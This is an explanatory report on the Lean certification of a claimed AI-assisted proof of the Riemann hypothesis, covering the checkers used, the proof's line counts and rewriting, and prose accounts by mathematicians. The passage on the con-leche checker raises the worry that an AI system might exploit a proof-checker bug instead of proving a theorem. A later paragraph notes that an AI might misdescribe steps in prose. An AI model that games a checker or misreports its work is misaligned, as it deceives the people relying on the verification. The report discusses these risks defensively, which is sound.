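The length hardly delayed the formal check. On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, certified the statement and proof of the original Riemann hypothesis. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the source files could not affect them.

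The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to certify because nobody had to interpret a new statement. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. OpenAI's claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture has a far smaller proof, but the meaning of its statement was disputed for weeks. An overseer who predicted from the size of the proofs which result would take longer to certify would have been wrong.

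The joint statement didn't cover the generalised hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all the files and found that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the proof yields another statement known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a good way to detect a mistake in a definition. The Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from his own checks. He ran them with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but he used his university's servers and published the scripts so that others can repeat the checks.

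The computing time depends on which part of the check one counts. Compiling the source files took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Once Sutherland had the exported proof, the independent checker nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Someone who trusts con-leche and already has the export therefore needs little computing time to check this enormous proof.

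Breitner's proof checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked. Simplifying a proof would be poor protection against that risk, since a short file can exploit a bug too, but a better checker helps with proofs of any length.

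### A length that nobody had tried to reduce

Alpöge suggested that much of his 17-million-line Lean proof could be unnecessary. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and he said that he should have cleaned it up.

He had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which several news outlets took seriously, but he later said the page count was a joke. He hadn't wanted to attach a poor AI-written paper to such an important problem and didn't think he could produce a readable one, so he used the Lean code to "lengthmaxx", slang for making something as long as possible. An overseer therefore can't learn anything about the mathematics from the page count.

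The line count does give an upper bound on how long a proof needs to be, but here the bound was very loose. If another team had released a two-million-line proof of the same theorems on 24 November, an overseer who preferred shorter proofs would have chosen it and then had to reverse that choice the next day.

### What automatic deletion could remove

Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map the original proof and make it smaller. They looked for code that the final theorems never use, directly or indirectly. IT之家 reports that removing it would shorten the proof by only about 8%, and that the reduced version never compiled. The report doesn't give the reason, but the removed code may have included something Lean needs that doesn't appear in the finished proof term, such as a notation that a later file uses.

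Even a successful 8% cut would have left about 16 million lines. So nearly all of what Alpöge called garbage was in use. Here is an invented example of how code can be in use and still be unnecessary:

```
File 1   For x ≥ 8, at most 2x/ln x primes are no larger than x.    900 lines
File 2   By file 1, at most x primes are no larger than x.            5 lines
File 3   A later argument uses the bound x from file 2.              40 lines
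```

A program that deletes unused code would keep all three files, because file 3 needs file 2 and file 2 needs file 1. But file 2 uses the strong result in file 1 only to prove that at most x of the whole numbers from 1 to x are prime, which is true because there are only x of them. A mathematician who saw the files together would notice this at once and delete file 1, but would also have to rewrite file 2 to prove the bound directly.

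The rh-trim project also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The other 93.4% builds the tools for it, including established theories that mathlib didn't have. These tools belonged in the count because nobody had reviewed them as a library or shown that other proofs need them. In this they differ from mathlib, which one ignores when counting the lines of an ordinary Lean proof. An overseer could still reasonably have reported the two parts separately.

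### Rewriting the proof

On 25 November, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau, several colleagues and Claude released two new versions. One is as compact as they could make it, and the other is for people to read. News reports often compared 17.4 million lines with 76,000, a reduction of 99.56%. The first number includes blank lines and comments (notes that Lean ignores), and the second leaves them out. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*, a summary of a report by the German news site heise, gives the totals that allow a fair comparison:

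| | Original | Compact version | Version for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 17,374,215 | About 113,000 | About 477,000 |
| Reduction in all lines | | 99.35% | 97.3% |
| Lines without comments and blank lines | Perhaps 15 million | About 76,000 | About 300,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 792 | 801 |

The original is therefore about 154 times as long as the compact version, while the mixed comparison gives a factor of 229. Sernau put the original at about 15 million lines but did not say what he counted. If he left out comments and blank lines, the factor for code alone is about 200.

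The number of files shrank even more than the number of lines, so the average file is longer in the compact version, at 143 lines instead of 99. If the 6.6% for the final argument refers to lines, that argument alone had about 1.1 million lines, ten times as many as the entire compact version, including all the tools it builds. In that case, Sernau's team must have shortened or replaced the final argument as well as cutting background material.

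Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method, but he described it roughly. He expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for ways to simplify it, and then packed the result into definitions again. This let him simplify across the boundaries between files. In the invented example, expansion would put the 900-line proof next to the weak claim it supports, where the waste is easy to see.

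The idea resembles cut elimination, and full expansion could make a proof grow just as explosively, so Sernau presumably expanded only parts of the proof at a time or stored each repeated passage only once. The trained simplifiers in earlier experiments mostly looked for a shorter proof of a fixed theorem. Here the team could also change the lemmas and definitions that connect thousands of theorems, so it had far more ways to simplify.

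Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Sernau's example is the material on Vandiver's conjecture, from algebraic number theory, which the new version avoids altogether. Replacing an argument changes the proof in a way that reorganising lemmas arguably doesn't. The 113,000 lines are therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of these theorems, rather than the length of Alpöge's original argument without its waste. Sernau hasn't said how much of the reduction in length came from new arguments.

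### How much the new versions save, and who has checked them

The compact version compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if mathlib is already compiled. IT之家 compares this with 21 hours for the original on a much more powerful machine. The time fell by a factor of 10 to 21, far less than the number of lines did. By this rough calculation, a line in the compact version takes 7 to 15 times as long to compile as one in the original. Part of this difference comes from the smaller machine, and the rest may come from denser code. An overseer who has to recompile the proof regularly still saves a lot of time, but should measure the time directly instead of inferring it from the line count.

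The new proof is about as certain as the old one. Rubinstein compiled the compact version, replayed it through Lean's kernel and confirmed that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The strictest mode of the comparator tool then confirmed that the theorems match the original statements, and all six of its kernels accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein ran this test without the sandbox that normally isolates the code, because his servers don't allow it, but Sutherland ran it inside the sandbox and got the same result. He checked both new versions, although Rubinstein's summary mentions the strictest test only for the compact one.

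These checks don't cover everything Anthropic has said about the new versions. According to the project's own description, Claude wrote all the Lean code and explanations, while people gave directions and suggestions. A proof checker can't confirm who wrote a file, or whether Sernau's description of the method is complete. According to the same project description, no mathematician has read the whole proof, and no mathematical paper accompanies it.

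Someone may well find an even shorter proof. The commenter jychang told Sernau that he had been working on his own version with GPT-6.2 Sol, an OpenAI model. He used one agent on a $100 subscription, and said that he had finished about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Anthropic released its version. At that rate, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines, a third fewer than the compact version's 76,000. This is weak evidence, because the remaining 30% might be the hardest part and nobody has checked the finished part. But five days of work is too little to assume that 76,000 lines is close to the minimum.

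A fair comparison of two proofs requires simplifying both with the same model and budget, as well as the same number of attempts. Jychang complained that Anthropic's staff had far more computing resources and could run many agents at once. If two AI companies submit competing proofs and only one can afford a week of intensive rewriting, its proof may end up shorter even if the other company had the simpler argument.

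An author can also shorten a Lean file by assuming more. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to the zeta functions of further number systems. An independent check confirmed that the new code compiles but relies on three additional axioms, which stand for theorems from the literature. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that someone still has to verify that the axioms match those theorems. The length of this code can't fairly be compared with that of Sernau's, since he assumed no such results. The extension is still evidence that Alpöge's method is more than a collection of tricks for one theorem, because it worked on related problems within nine days.

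### The longer version is the one for readers

Anthropic's two versions prove the same theorems, and the same team released them on the same day, so they allow an unusually clean comparison between a short proof and one that its authors consider readable. The version for readers is about four times as long, counting either all lines or only code.

Most of the extra length is code. The version for readers is about 364,000 lines longer than the compact version, with 224,000 more lines of code and 140,000 more comments and blank lines. The extra code may spell out steps that the compact version leaves to automation, or state intermediate claims that a proof uses only once, but nobody has published a breakdown. The two versions have almost the same number of files, so the team didn't make the proof more readable just by dividing it into smaller pieces.

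The original is longer still and very hard to read. Only one of its 175,187 files contained any comments. The version that Anthropic offers as the most readable is the middle one in length. A score that rewards short proofs would rightly prefer both new versions to the original, but it would also choose the compact version for a reader who would be better off with the other. An overseer who wants to study the proof could use the line count to reject the original, and then ignore the count when choosing between the two new versions.

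"Readable" is Anthropic's own label, however, and machine checks can confirm only that this version is valid. At 50 lines a page, it would fill about 9,500 pages, and the compact version about 2,300. Hardly anyone will read either from beginning to end. Readers are more likely to look up one part of the argument, and for that, the guides and comments in the version for readers may matter more than its total length.

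### Accounts in ordinary mathematics

Mathematicians began writing the proof out in prose almost immediately. Rubinstein released a 164-page draft on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. Both predate the shorter Lean proofs. He wrote them with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and specialised the argument to the Riemann zeta function.

The second draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. It also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

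The 101 pages added to the draft overnight show exactly where the account is still incomplete. The first draft was shorter partly because it left that out, so an overseer who compared only page counts might wrongly think the draft got worse. For a prose proof, an overseer should consider the number of unproved claims before the number of pages. Rubinstein makes these claims easy to count by numbering them.

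Other accounts are much longer. Root.cz reports 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and 1,155 from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI systems did a substantial part of the work on both. The first is 46% longer than the second, although both describe the same proof, so a good deal of their length must depend on choices about what to spell out. These page counts don't show whether the Riemann proof is simpler than OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript, because the theorems are different and readers in one subject may know far more of the background than readers in the other.

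Rubinstein has also explained the central argument in 15 steps. One main idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest example of this conflict, a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000. A reader can learn something from this idea without seeing the rest of the proof, and might recognise it in another problem. But a reader couldn't tell from a line count that the proof contains it. A count of steps wouldn't help much either, since each of the 15 corresponds on average to about 7,500 lines of the compact version.

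These explanations are valuable even though they are incomplete, but Lean checks only the code, so it won't detect a step that an AI system misdescribes in the prose. The reader may then learn an argument that doesn't work, while believing that 17 million lines of verified Lean support it. To rule this out, someone has to compare the prose with the formal proof, or work through the prose as carefully as a referee would.

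At the beginning of December, no one had completed a full independent review of these accounts. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was delighted to see the problem solved, but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI system had produced the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports him saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. He said this after the compact version was released, so making the proof 154 times shorter had not yet been enough for anyone to fully understand it.

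The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, hasn't decided how to treat the proof. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A successful check in Lean meets none of these conditions by itself. A shorter proof may make acceptance easier, but mathematicians still need time to read it.
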